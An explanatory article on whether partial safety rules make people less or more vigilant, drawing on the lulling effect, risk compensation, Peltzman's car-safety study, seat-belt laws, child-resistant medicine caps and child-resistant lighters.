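# Does partial safety regulation make people more or less watchful about technological risk?

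## What does it mean for a safety rule to lower or raise vigilance?

Partial regulation is a binding safety rule that covers only some of the products, firms, hazards or stages that could cause a given kind of harm. Most safety law is partial, because legislators seldom know every source of a danger when they write a rule and seldom have the votes or staff to cover all the sources they do know.

People disagree about how such a rule affects the dangers it doesn't cover. One view is that people relax when they see that the government has acted, even about the uncovered dangers. The other is that even a narrow rule gives officials staff, data and legal powers, which they then use to find the next danger. The debate began with the American safety agencies of the 1970s and has since spread to banking, computer security and laws on the most capable AI models.

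In this debate, vigilance is the effort people and institutions put into noticing, checking and reducing a risk. It is separate from the size of the risk, so a rule that lowers vigilance can still save lives. For example, a family can worry less about fire in a year when its chance of a fire has fallen by half.

### What a partial rule leaves out

The American standard for child-resistant cigarette lighters is a useful example because it is narrow in more than one way and its effects are well documented. It applies to disposable and novelty lighters made or imported after 12 July 1994. Manufacturers must test each design on panels of children aged 42 to 51 months, and at least 85% of the children must fail to operate it.

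The standard is limited in both the products and the hazards it covers. It left out multi-purpose lighters, such as those used for barbecues and fireplaces, which came under a separate standard only if made or imported after 22 December 2000. It addresses small children playing with lighters, but not lighters that malfunction. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which wrote the standard, was still voting in April 2005 on the first of three steps towards a rule on malfunctions (CPSC, 2005).

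Other rules cover only certain actors. A capital requirement may apply to banks but not to funds that make similar loans. Still other rules apply only above a size or capability threshold. SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

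The kind of limit affects what can go wrong. If a rule covers only some products, a buyer may assume that similar products meet the same standard. If it covers only some hazards, the buyer may assume that a product that meets it is safe in every respect. Rules limited by actor or threshold can also fail without any misunderstanding, because a firm that understands the rule can arrange its business to fall outside it.

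### Whose vigilance?

A safety rule can raise vigilance in some groups and lower it in others. At least four groups matter, and they do quite different jobs, but talk of "lulling the public" lumps them together.

Users show vigilance by taking ordinary precautions, such as keeping a lighter on a high shelf. Regulated firms show it in how they design and test products and search for faults. A lighter maker that runs the required test panels checks more than it did before, but it may also stop looking for dangers that the panels do not measure.

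The public and its legislators seldom handle the hazard themselves, so their vigilance is political. It depends on whether they know what the law covers and whether they still want more regulation. A 2019 survey of 2,015 American adults for the lighter maker BIC (2019) found that 77% did not know that child resistance was the only safety requirement for lighters sold in the country. BIC has a commercial interest in alarm about untested lighters, and the survey does not prove that the law caused people's ignorance of it. Still, people who believe that a rule already exists have little reason to ask for it. A proposed safety law can also draw attention to a risk. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI, though he also criticized its narrow coverage for risking a "false sense of security".

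The remaining group consists of regulators and outside investigators, including journalists, academics and independent testers. Their ability to discover risks depends on institutional capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, legal powers, data and routines that let a public body find risks and act on them. To measure the effect of the lighter standard, CPSC staff asked fire departments to report fires that children had started with any type of lighter, including types the standard didn't cover. *Study of the effectiveness of the US safety standard* (Smith, Greene and Singh, 2002) reported that 46 of the 191 such fires started by children under five involved multi-purpose lighters. By the time the CPSC required those lighters to be child-resistant too, it had identified 237 fires from them since 1988, with 45 deaths. In this case, the regulator's attention did spread beyond the products its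 first rule covered, though it might have noticed the fires without any lighter rule.

Critics of partial regulation often fear crowding out, in which a narrower measure displaces wider scrutiny, precaution or regulation. This can happen in any of the four groups, but evidence about one group is weak evidence about the others. For example, a survey of parents cannot show whether a legislature has lost interest.

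### When taking less care is a mistake

Risk compensation means taking less care, or more risk, because a safety measure has made an activity safer. Hedlund, who reviewed the idea in a lecture on injury prevention, says people "use up" the additional safety. The lulling effect is narrower and means taking less care because one overestimates how much protection the measure gives. The two look the same to an observer, who sees only that someone has stopped taking a precaution.

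Viscusi (2006), in *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, sets out the difference in a short model. A person chooses a level of effort *e*, and the government chooses a level of protection *f*. Together they determine the probability of an accident, *p(e, f)*, which falls as either one rises. An accident costs *z*, and effort has its own cost, *v(e)*. The person picks the effort that makes the sum

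*v(e) + p(e, f) × z*

as small as possible, and so keeps adding effort until the last bit costs as much as the harm it prevents. Now the government raises *f*. If effort prevents less harm when protection is stronger, which is the usual assumption, the stopping point comes sooner and the person takes less care. Nobody in the model has made an error.

Suppose that each month a parent spends $5 worth of effort keeping lighters locked away, which prevents $8 worth of expected harm. If child-resistant lighters reduce that benefit to $3, a parent who stops locking them away has judged correctly and is not complacent. But if the new lighters are less effective than the parent thinks, and locking them away still prevents $6 worth of harm, a parent who stops is complacent, because they give up $6 of safety to save $5 of effort.

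In Viscusi's model, people who correctly judge how much a safety rule protects them could end up at greater risk than before the rule only under strong restrictions on the shape of the functions. This can happen more easily if they overestimate the protection. In the model, the person who chooses how much care to take also bears the loss. If the loss falls partly on others, even a well-informed person may take less care than would be best for everyone. Economists usually use "moral hazard" to mean taking more risk, or monitoring less, because someone else will bear part of the loss. Viscusi also uses the term more loosely for any drop in precaution that follows a safety rule.

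A third reason people take less care is that a rule can make a precaution more tiresome, so they skip it whatever they believe about the danger. Viscusi (1984), in *The Lulling Effect*, the article on medicine bottles that gave the phenomenon its name, noted that parents might leave protective caps off because they are hard to open. Something similar happens with lighters. Smith and colleagues examined 59 child-resistant lighters collected after fires started by under-fives, and found that someone had defeated the mechanism on 13 of them. Tampered lighters are bound to be overrepresented among those that have caused fires, so the share across all households was presumably lower.

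To tell a mistake from a reasonable adjustment, a researcher has to compare what people believe with what the device does. The evidence on lighters is mixed. In the BIC survey, as reported in CSP Daily News' *3 Insights BIC's 2019 Lighter Safety Report*, 37% of parents wrongly believed that a child cannot light a child-resistant lighter, though the standard allows up to 15% of test children to succeed. Viscusi and Cavallo (1994), in *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions*, gave child-resistant lighters to 200 people in a field test. The subjects came to see lighters as safer, but there was no clear-cut evidence that they overestimated the improvement, and Viscusi and Cavallo estimated that the mechanism would prevent far more injuries than any loss of care would cause. The field test is the better guide to behaviour because it linked beliefs to precautions, while the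 survey shows only that a sizeable minority of parents hold a belief that could lull them into taking less care.

The same difficulty arises with professionals who monitor systems. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, relays the argument that a controller is complacent only if he or she checks something less often than is optimal, and that the optimal rate is very hard to define. A fall in inspections, audits or news stories therefore shows complacency only if the remaining danger deserved more checking than it received.

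### Counting the harm

Whether a rule made people less watchful and whether it made them less safe are separate questions, and simple accounting keeps them apart:

change in total harm = direct protective effect + response in care on covered hazards + spillover to uncovered hazards

The direct effect is what the rule would achieve if everybody behaved as before. The response in care is the harm added or removed because people behave differently around the covered hazard. Spillover is the change in harm among products, people or firms that the rule does not cover. Either of the last two can be a reduction in harm, since a rule may also make people more careful.

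A hypothetical rule requires a safety device on some products in a market. Before the rule, the covered products cause 100 injuries a year and the uncovered ones cause 50.

| | Covered | Uncovered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Device alone, behaviour unchanged | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Users take less care with covered products | 44 | 50 | 94 |
| Users also take less care with uncovered products | 44 | 60 | 104 |

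The three terms are −60, +4 and +10, so the rule reduces injuries by 46, almost a third of the total, even though users become less vigilant about everything and the uncovered products become a fifth more dangerous.

The offset expresses how much of the expected gain the changes in behaviour consumed:

offset = 1 − (actual reduction ÷ reduction expected with unchanged behaviour)

In the example, the offset is 1 − 46/60, or 23%. A researcher who looked only at the covered products would have found 1 − 56/60, about 7%, and missed most of the loss. At an offset of 100% the rule achieves nothing, and above that it does net harm. With covered injuries at 44, the offset would reach 100% if injuries from uncovered products rose by 56, from 50 to 106, an increase of 112%. The required percentage increase gets smaller as the uncovered share of the danger grows. If the uncovered products had caused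 500 injuries to begin with, an increase of about 11% would have cancelled the gain.

Traffic researchers have long used an equivalent measure. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Evans (1991) writes the actual change in safety as (1 + *f*) times the change engineers would expect, where *f* is road users' reaction, so the offset is −*f*. In one experiment he describes, drivers in a car with better acceleration had an extra half-second to cross in front of oncoming traffic. They used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps, an offset of 74%. The offset exceeded 100% at painted pedestrian crosswalks. In a five-year count at 400 marked and 400 unmarked crossings, cars hit about twice as many people at the marked ones, relative to the number crossing. The offset can also fall below zero. After the United States imposed a 55 mph speed limit in 1974, crash rates also declined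 on roads that the limit did not affect, though so much else changed that year that Evans would not confidently credit the limit.

Evans disliked the term "risk compensation" for these results because it names a cause before anyone has demonstrated one. The same caution applies to the 23% offset, which could come from sensible adjustment, from lulling, or from users removing a device they found a nuisance.

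The accounting misses effects that appear after a study ends. If officials learn from a narrow rule and extend it six years later, the injuries the extension prevents should be subtracted from the spillover total, but a two-year study will not include them.

### Separating the rule from everything else

Injuries rise and fall for many reasons, so a rule's effect is hard to isolate. Viscusi, in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, attributed a rise in poisonings from medicines the rule did not cover to lulling, but acknowledged that he could not separate the rule's precise contribution from other changes in behaviour during the 1970s. The standard remedy is difference-in-differences, which estimates a rule's effect by comparing the change in a group the rule covers with the change in a group it does not. The estimate is correct only if the two groups would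 have changed in parallel without the rule.

In the lighter study, Smith and colleagues applied this logic by comparing fires started by children under five with fires started by older children. The standard was meant to stop only the younger group. In the 1985–87 sample, young children started 80 fires with cigarette lighters and older children started 33. In the 1997–99 sample, the figures were 144 and 154. The samples came from different sets of fire departments, so the change in totals means little, but the younger group's share fell from 71% to 48%. Adjusted for population, young children's fires fell 58% relative to older children's. Smoke alarms and the decline of smoking should have affected both age groups about equally, so they should not affect the comparison.

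Partial regulation can mislead this method because the obvious comparison group is whatever the rule leaves uncovered, which is where spillover occurs. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026), a paper on statistical method, makes the general point that an untreated neighbour may share a policy's spillover. In the invented example, covered injuries fell by 56 and uncovered ones rose by 10. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second change from the first and gives 66 injuries prevented, when the rule prevented 46 on net. The less careful the rule makes people with uncovered products, the more effective it appears. If the rule instead makes people more careful everywhere, the comparison group also improves, and the method understates the benefit. A safer comparison uses a place or population that neither the rule nor news of it has reached.

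The lighter estimate is open to the same doubt. Older children can often work a child-resistant lighter, so if parents had begun leaving lighters about, older children would have started more fires and the standard would have appeared more effective than it was. But to explain the whole result, parental carelessness would have had to raise older children's fires by nearly 140% without changing the number younger children started, which is hard to believe. Smith and colleagues estimate that the standard prevented 3,300 fires and 100 deaths in 1998. That year, under-fives playing with multi-purpose lighters, which the standard didn't cover, caused about 800 fires and 20 deaths. Even on the extreme assumption that lulling caused all of these, the standard would have reduced fires by about 2,500 and deaths by about 80 overall.

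## Do people take more risks when the law makes a product safer?

Most of the evidence on risk compensation comes from roads, where governments have required safer cars since the 1960s and keep good records of deaths. The debate grew quickly after the economist Sam Peltzman concluded in a 1975 article, *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, that the first American car-safety rules had not reduced road deaths.

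### Peltzman's argument

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began requiring several safety devices in new cars. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) lists seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without such devices. These studies assumed that people would drive the safer cars the same way they had driven the old ones.

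Peltzman dropped that assumption. His driver wants speed and thrills, which he called "driving intensity", and accepts a higher risk of death to get them. A seat belt makes a crash less deadly, so driving faster now adds less to the driver's risk of death. The driver therefore goes faster, just as people usually buy more of something when its price falls. Crashes become more frequent but less deadly for people in the car. A pedestrian gets no protection from the driver's belt, so the theory predicts that some deaths will shift from people in cars to people outside them.

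A textbook chapter, LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, turns this into a small model. Let *r* be the risk of an accident, *I* the driving intensity and *S* the quality of the car's safety features. The driver can have intensity *I = S × r*, so a safer car gives more intensity for the same risk. The driver picks the risk that maximizes

*(1 − r) × I = S × r × (1 − r)*

With *S* = 1, the driver's best choice is a risk of 50% and an intensity of 0.5. (The risk is unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple.) Doubling *S* would cut the risk to 25% if the driver kept the same intensity. But *S* multiplies the whole expression, so changing it doesn't change the best *r*. The driver therefore doubles the intensity and keeps the risk at 50%, an offset of 100%.

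That result depends on the driver's tastes. Suppose extra speed loses its appeal more quickly, so the driver maximizes *−1/I − 4r* instead. The risk again starts at 50%, but doubling *S* lowers it to about 35%, an offset of roughly 41%. The theory gives a reason to expect some offset, but we need data to know how large it is.

Peltzman related trends in road deaths to economic and other variables, estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules, and compared that with the actual rate. His most confident conclusion was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". In the trends over time, the rules seemed to have saved some people in cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. His cross-sectional comparisons did not show that shift. He was more cautious about the cause than about the overall effect. In *Regulation of Automobile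 Safety*, a report published in December 1975, he found the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

### The first re-examinations

Joksch soon challenged the method in *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976), rebuilding the equations and finding them too unstable to be useful for prediction. This was a serious objection, because Peltzman's finding of no benefit depended on predicting how many people would have died without the rules. Joksch also argued that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones.

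Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that Peltzman's figures for deaths outside cars combined motorcyclists with pedestrians, so a sharp rise in motorcycling could look like worse driving by motorists. When Robertson adjusted for the number of cars and motorcycles involved and removed some proxy measures, his results from the same model indicated that regulation had reduced deaths. He found no effect on pedestrians.

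Later economists mostly found a much smaller offset than Peltzman had. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also used trends over time and found some offset, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. These studies weaken the claim of a complete offset, but they can't establish how large the offset was because the federal rules applied nationwide, leaving no unregulated states to compare with.

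Peltzman later called the work "primitive". In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, an interview with Chicago Booth Review (2016), he said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He stood by his claim that regulation provokes some offsetting behaviour, because it forbids people to do what they want but doesn't stop them wanting to do it. He thought the remaining dispute was about how large the response is in particular cases. He also said he had never advised anyone not to wear a seat belt.

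David Henderson, who attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented the results, pointed out on Econlib in 2023 that the more intensive driving that causes an offset also benefits drivers by saving them time. Peltzman asked whether the rules reduced deaths, which is a narrower question than whether they left people better off. But the time saved does little for pedestrians, who bear part of the added risk.

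### Evidence from seat-belt laws

Laws requiring people to wear seat belts gave researchers a better test. New York adopted the first such law in the United States in December 1984, and by 1997 every other state except New Hampshire had followed. Because the states acted at different times, researchers could compare those that already had a law with those that did not. Deaths outside cars are especially informative because a seat belt can affect a pedestrian only by changing how people drive.

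Early studies reached conflicting results. In 1991, the economists William Evans and John Graham compared states and found a significant increase in deaths among people outside cars, according to Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003). But Evans and Graham had no data on how many people wore seat belts. Cohen and Einav collected this data for the 50 states and the District of Columbia, covering 1983 to 1997.

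Comparing seat belt use with deaths is misleading without adjusting for lasting differences between states. Before that adjustment, higher belt use went with more deaths both inside and outside cars. The likelier explanation is that people buckle up more where driving is more dangerous, not that belts kill the people who wear them.

Cohen and Einav therefore used only the changes in belt use that the laws caused. Primary enforcement laws, which let police stop a car just because someone in it is unbelted, raised belt use by about 22 percentage points. Secondary enforcement laws, which let police fine unbelted people only after stopping the car for another offence, raised it by about 11 points. By this estimate, a 1% increase in belt use reduced deaths inside cars by about 0.13% and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them.

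That doesn't prove the effect was zero. About 35,000 people died in cars each year and only 5,000 outside them, so deaths outside cars are harder to estimate. At the upper end of the 95% margin of error, extra deaths outside cars would have offset about 20% to 40% of the lives saved inside, depending on which of the two main equations one uses. A complete offset is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is possible.

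*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) supports the same reading. It reproduced the earlier results and extended the data to 2019, by which time 21 more states had moved from secondary to primary enforcement. Primary laws reduced deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%. Most estimates showed no effect on deaths outside cars, but when Anderson and colleagues gave more weight to populous states, three of four estimates linked the switch to primary enforcement with more of these deaths.

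Belt laws have saved fewer lives than crash research would predict, and the gap remains a puzzle. The federal government estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000. By the offset formula, the shortfall is 46% to 73%.

Maheshri and Winston (2026) describe a similar gap across the literature in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*. Crash tests and police crash reports suggest that seat belts cut deaths by 40% to 60%, while studies of whole states suggest about 10%. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the first figure measures the wearer's risk and the second measures deaths across the whole population. If a belt cuts its wearer's risk of death by 45% and half of people wear one, a 1% rise in the number of wearers should reduce total deaths by about 0.29%. The observed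 reduction of 0.13% is a little under half that.

Compensation could explain the shortfall, but so could the fact that cautious people, who were already less likely to crash, are more likely to obey belt laws. The second explanation fits the evidence better, because reckless driving by belted motorists should also have killed more pedestrians. Cohen and Einav found no significant rise in accidents either, in a smaller sample of 17 states. Still, some kinds of compensation might not increase deaths outside cars. Maheshri and Winston give the example of a driver who feels safe enough with a belt to go out in a snowstorm, when there may be few pedestrians about.

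In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, the traffic researcher Leonard Evans accounted for the fact that cautious people buckle up first, and found that expected and actual savings then roughly matched. He judged the offset from belt laws to be between 10% and −20%, where a negative figure means that people drove more carefully. He suggested that fastening a belt may remind drivers that they could crash.

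### Do people aim for a fixed level of risk?

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman. His theory of risk homeostasis holds that drivers regulate risk as a thermostat regulates temperature. Each driver has a target level of risk per hour on the road, and if a safer car or road pushes the risk below the target, the driver takes more chances until the risk returns to it. In this strong form, the theory implies that drivers always cancel the whole safety gain by taking more risks, and that lasting gains come only from changing the target.

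Some evidence does seem to fit the idea that people adjust their caution to keep risk at a steady level. When Sweden and Iceland switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, road deaths fell substantially in both countries, although people had expected them to rise, at least for a while. Drivers presumably took extra care.

But the strong theory also implies that risk per hour should stay roughly constant across roads and decades, and it does not. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Evans notes that American deaths per mile were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. Minor rural highways were more than nine times as deadly per mile as urban interstates. Evans argues that no reasonable conversion from miles to hours could eliminate such large differences. The belt laws are further evidence against a 100% offset, since deaths inside cars fell and stayed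 down.

A defender could reply that drivers hold constant the risk they feel, which may differ from the risk they face. This may be true, but unless someone can measure felt risk separately from behaviour, the claim fits any result and can't be used to predict how many people a safety rule will save.

### When people respond

The size of the offset varies, and Hedlund's injury-prevention lecture gives four conditions that make compensation likely. People must notice the safety measure, it must affect them in a way they feel, they must have a motive to change their behaviour, and they must have enough control over the outcome to do so.

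Seat belts meet only some of these conditions. Drivers know they are wearing one, often have a reason to hurry, and can choose their speed. But a belt doesn't change how the car handles, and it helps only in a serious crash, which is unlikely on any given trip. This fits a test-track study in which drivers did not systematically change speed when they put a belt on or took it off.

Brakes and tyres are different, because drivers feel them all the time. Swedish researchers secretly measured cars on a curve and found that drivers with studded tyres went faster, though they kept a larger safety margin than drivers without studs. Anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking in a hard stop, produced a bigger response. One analyst had predicted that they would reduce severe crashes in Germany by 10% to 15%. But when researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with and without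 them, the two groups had about the same total number of crashes. The random assignment matters because riskier drivers may choose to buy anti-lock brakes. The crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were milder than the ones they prevented, so the brakes probably still improved safety somewhat.

At the other extreme, nobody notices measures such as reinforcing beams inside car doors. Evans found no case in which an invisible measure had produced a measurable change in behavior.

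Motor racing shows that whether a safety device leads people to take more risks depends on the user as well as the device. The Fraser Institute cites a 2010 study of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, which found that compulsory head-and-neck restraints almost eliminated serious driver injuries while accidents per race increased. Like a seat belt, the restraint helps only in a crash. But racing drivers have more reason than ordinary motorists to respond to that protection, because they face much more danger and a little more speed can win a race. Drivers in the Indianapolis 500, another American race, have historically died at 1,400 times the ordinary rate per mile.

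Not every finding fits Hedlund's conditions. In 2006, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering found that riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of both early anti-lock brakes and early airbags. The finding on brakes fits the conditions, but the one on airbags doesn't, because an airbag is normally out of sight and does nothing until a crash. Perhaps the first buyers were unusually aware of their airbags because they had chosen and paid for them.

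### Driver-assistance systems

Automatic emergency braking in newer cars acts only when a collision is imminent, so a driver may go for months without noticing it. Systems that steer and control speed work for long stretches of a trip, and the driver feels them throughout. They also let the driver use up the added safety in a new way, by looking away from the road. Hedlund's conditions therefore suggest that drivers would respond little to emergency braking and more to continuous assistance, mostly by paying less attention rather than by driving faster.

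Even emergency braking can change people's behavior if they know about it and want to try it out. Evans thought he had been at greatest risk of a rear-end collision as a passenger in a car demonstrating an experimental radar brake designed to prevent such collisions.

The crash evidence so far is encouraging. Maheshri, Winston and a colleague (2025) compared otherwise identical cars with and without assistance features, which was possible because carmakers often introduced the features on some versions of a model before others. They concluded that even low levels of automation can reduce accidents and deaths. This is a net result, so it includes the harm from any drivers who became careless. It suggests that the offset was below 100%, but drivers may still have become less attentive. If a system prevents ten crashes and inattention causes four, the crash records show six fewer crashes and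 the offset is 40%.

National trends can't fill this gap. The American death rate per mile has not improved since 2010 even as cars have gained new safety features, but phone use and much else changed in the same period, which also included the pandemic. Maheshri and Winston suggest using sensors in cars and along roads to record driving continuously, including when nothing goes wrong. Researchers could then compare driving with and without a safety device to see whether people drive faster or pay less attention with it.

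### How large is the offset?

The size of the offset varies from case to case. For seat belts, the best estimate is close to zero, though an offset of 20% to 40% is hard to exclude. The offset is often much larger for changes that drivers can feel. It was 74% in the acceleration experiment described earlier, and in the Munich trial it was about 100% measured by crashes, but less measured by harm.

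The offset grows when a measure makes a crash less likely in a way the user can feel, and when the user gains something by taking more risk. It can exceed 100% when the measure also makes mistakes more likely. When Israel tried making green traffic lights blink for their last two or three seconds, to warn drivers that yellow was coming, crashes increased. The warning seems to have led some drivers to try to beat the light, and those who changed their minds and braked were liable to be hit from behind.

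## Does protecting some products make people careless about the rest?

Medicine cabinets are a better test than cars. A car-safety rule usually covers the whole car, so we can learn little from road deaths about dangers that a rule leaves out. In the 1970s, an American family could keep aspirin in a bottle that a small child could hardly open, next to another painkiller in a bottle that opened easily. If the safer bottle made parents careless about the whole cabinet, poisonings from the other painkiller should have risen.

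### Safety caps

In 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other drugs. Viscusi's 1984 article on the lulling effect found no change in the trend of aspirin poisonings after the rule took effect. But the rate of poisonings from other painkillers rose from 1.1 per 1,000 children under five in 1971 to 1.5 in 1980, and 47% of that rise remained unexplained after Viscusi accounted for growing sales. He concluded that the rule had done net harm, causing about 3,500 extra painkiller poisonings a year.

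People sometimes misreport that figure as a count of deaths. Wichita Liberty's *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous*, a blog post that reprints the article's conclusion, says that 3,500 more children died each year. The article counted poisonings, most of which children survive. Aspirin and its substitutes together killed 58 children under five in 1970, according to *Unintentional Poisoning Among Young Children*, a 1983 bulletin from the federal Centers for Disease Control.

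Viscusi suggested several ways caps could have backfired. Some parents may have left them off, and others may have taken "childproof" literally and put the bottles within a child's reach, even though a cap could pass the test if some children managed to open it. Neither habit explains why poisonings would rise from products that weren't required to have the caps. To explain that, Viscusi relied on the idea that precautions are indivisible, meaning that parents take precautions for the cabinet as a whole rather than for each bottle.

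Suppose that locking the medicine cabinet takes effort that a parent values at $5 a month and prevents all the expected harm, $6 from aspirin and $2 from an uncapped painkiller. Safety caps then cut the expected harm from unlocked aspirin to $2. Locking the cabinet now prevents only $4 of harm, so the parent stops, and the child can reach the uncapped painkiller too. Expected harm rises from zero to $4 a month, though the parent has judged everything correctly. Spillover to uncovered products can therefore happen without anyone making a mistake. Viscusi thought it possible but unlikely that fully rational decisions could produce an effect as large as the one he found, and he preferred to explain it by caps having lulled parents.

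Viscusi's data can't settle this question, because they record poisonings and not what parents did with the bottles. The safety-cap rule also applied to the whole country at once, so there was no group of families without caps for comparison. In his 1985 article, Viscusi again reported no downward shift in poisonings from capped products, and blamed this partly on parents who left the caps off. The CDC bulletin lists misused packaging and improper storage among the causes of the remaining poisonings, but it doesn't show that parents had become more careless since 1972.

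Child poisoning also increased in those years for reasons that probably had nothing to do with bottle caps. Carbon monoxide killed 14 children under five in 1973 and 34 in 1978, while carbon monoxide deaths among people aged five and over rose by only 5%. The CDC did not fully understand why. Painkiller poisonings could also have risen for reasons unrelated to caps. Viscusi's adjustment for sales would not account for a change in the kind of painkiller families bought, such as a switch to sweeter products for children.

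Another weakness of counts of non-fatal child poisonings is that they include only cases that somebody notices and reports. Poison control centers were publicizing their telephone numbers, and more watchful parents are more likely to call, so a rise in reported poisonings could partly reflect greater vigilance.

### Why other studies credit the caps

Other researchers concluded that caps worked well on the products they covered. *Effect of Safety Packaging on Aspirin Ingestion by Children* compared ingestions before the rule with those two to three years after it. It credited the packaging with reducing the number of children who swallowed baby aspirin by 45% to 55%, and the number who swallowed other aspirin by 40% to 45%.

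Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), studied deaths from prescription drugs, which also had to have the caps. In *The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs*, published in the medical journal JAMA in 1996, he projected how many young children would have died without them. The actual death rate was about 45% lower than he projected, or about 460 fewer deaths. He later credited the caps on aspirin with saving lives too. For aspirin and prescription drugs together, CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* gives an estimate of about 700 children saved since the early 1970s, after allowing for changes in how much medicine people used and for the general decline in accidental child deaths. The commission enforces the packaging rules, so it had an interest in a favourable answer.

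Everyone agrees that the harm from aspirin fell, and the dispute is mostly about what would have happened without the caps. According to the CDC, reports of young children swallowing aspirin and its substitutes dropped by 65% after Congress passed the packaging law in 1970, and deaths dropped from 58 in 1970 to 18 in 1978. Viscusi's finding of no shift fits such a steep fall only if the decline had begun before the caps or had another cause, such as falling sales. A simple before-and-after comparison would count that part of the decline as an effect of the caps.

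The conflict is sharper for prescription drugs, because Viscusi reported a pattern similar to the one he found for painkillers. The results may differ partly because he counted poisonings while Rodgers counted deaths. A child slowed down by a cap may swallow one or two pills instead of a fatal handful, which prevents a death but still counts as a poisoning. Rodgers also had about two decades of experience to draw on, whereas Viscusi's painkiller figures stopped in 1980, when families had had less time to replace old bottles and get used to the new ones.

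Rodgers has the better evidence on whether caps protected children from the drugs they covered, because deaths rarely go unrecorded and his data covered a longer period. But he didn't test for spillover, so caps could still have made parents more careless with everything else, even if they saved hundreds of children from prescription drugs.

The CDC's figures on emergency-room visits by children under five offer a rough check:

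| | 1974 | 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits due to regulated products | 48,000 (2.9 per 1,000 children) | 34,000 (2.0) |
| Visits due to unregulated products | 51,000 (3.2 per 1,000 children) | 56,000 (3.3) |

The rate for unregulated products barely changed, which makes a general collapse in parents' care unlikely, but a smaller effect is possible. The series begins two years after the aspirin rule, so it would not show a sudden change in 1972 or 1973, and a fall in other poisonings could hide a rise in those from painkillers.

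Viscusi's 3,500 extra poisonings would equal only a quarter of the drop of 14,000 visits among regulated products. The comparison is loose, because the figures may count different things and Viscusi would not credit the caps with the drop. Still, his conclusion of net harm depends heavily on his finding that caps did nothing for the products they covered. If caps accounted for even a third of the drop in poisonings from regulated products, they prevented more poisonings than he thought they caused.

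### Lighters

The lighter maker BIC worried that child-resistant lighters might backfire, as child-resistant caps seemed to have done. In 1990 it commissioned the field study described earlier, in which Viscusi and Cavallo placed test lighters in 200 homes with young children in New York, Chicago and Memphis, and questioned the parents before and after.

The parents' rating of the danger from lighters fell by 38%, and their concern with safety fell by 37%. More than 80% agreed at least somewhat that the new lighters would give them peace of mind and make it less necessary to talk to their children about lighter safety. Forty-eight percent expected parents in general to be less careful about where they put lighters.

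Viscusi and Cavallo also tested the children. After a demonstration, 38% could work an ordinary lighter, but only 5% could work the child-resistant one, a reduction of 87%. Parents' ratings of the danger had fallen by less than half as much. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because survey ratings aren't probabilities, but they fit the study's conclusion that parents had not clearly overestimated the improvement. Viscusi and Cavallo predicted that the new design would cut injuries by 50% to 85%, even allowing for the loss of care.

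The federal standard took effect in July 1994. Emergency-room records from a national sample of hospitals show what happened to injuries from cigarette lighters between 1990 and 2019:

| Age | Yearly injuries per 100,000 people before the rule | Fall after the rule | Estimated fall due to the rule, using adults as the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 5.3 | 78% | 71% |
| 5 to 17 | 2.6 | 50% | 38% |
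| Adults | 1.1 | 37% | – |

Adults are the comparison group because smoking declined over the period, which would have reduced lighter injuries at every age. The last column subtracts the adult decline in injuries per 100,000 people. If the decline in smoking instead reduced injuries by the same percentage in each age group, the rule's effect would be about 65% for under-fives and 21% for older children.

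The records also cover only four years before the rule. Between 1990 and 1993, the injury rate more than tripled among under-fives but rose by only 38% among adults. This difference was not statistically significant, but it makes the size of the effect less certain. Even so, a 78% fall that lasted for 25 years is difficult to attribute to other causes.

The same injury data can put the offset, the share of the expected reduction lost to careless parents, at 18%, −17% or roughly zero, depending on the expected reduction one starts from. Starting from 87%, the offset is 1 − 71/87, or 18%, but the 87% comes from a single BIC design. Under the 1994 standard, a lighter could pass if 15% of the children managed to work it. Compared with the 38% who could work an ordinary lighter, that is a reduction of only 61%, which gives an offset of about −17%, as if parents had grown more careful. The CPSC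 assumed that half of children could work an ordinary lighter and so expected a 70% reduction, almost exactly what occurred, which gives an offset of roughly zero.

The two percentages measure different things. A child at home may have much longer with a lighter than the few minutes allowed in a test, where an adult is watching. Some injuries don't involve a child lighting anything, and some families would have kept using old lighters for a while after 1994.

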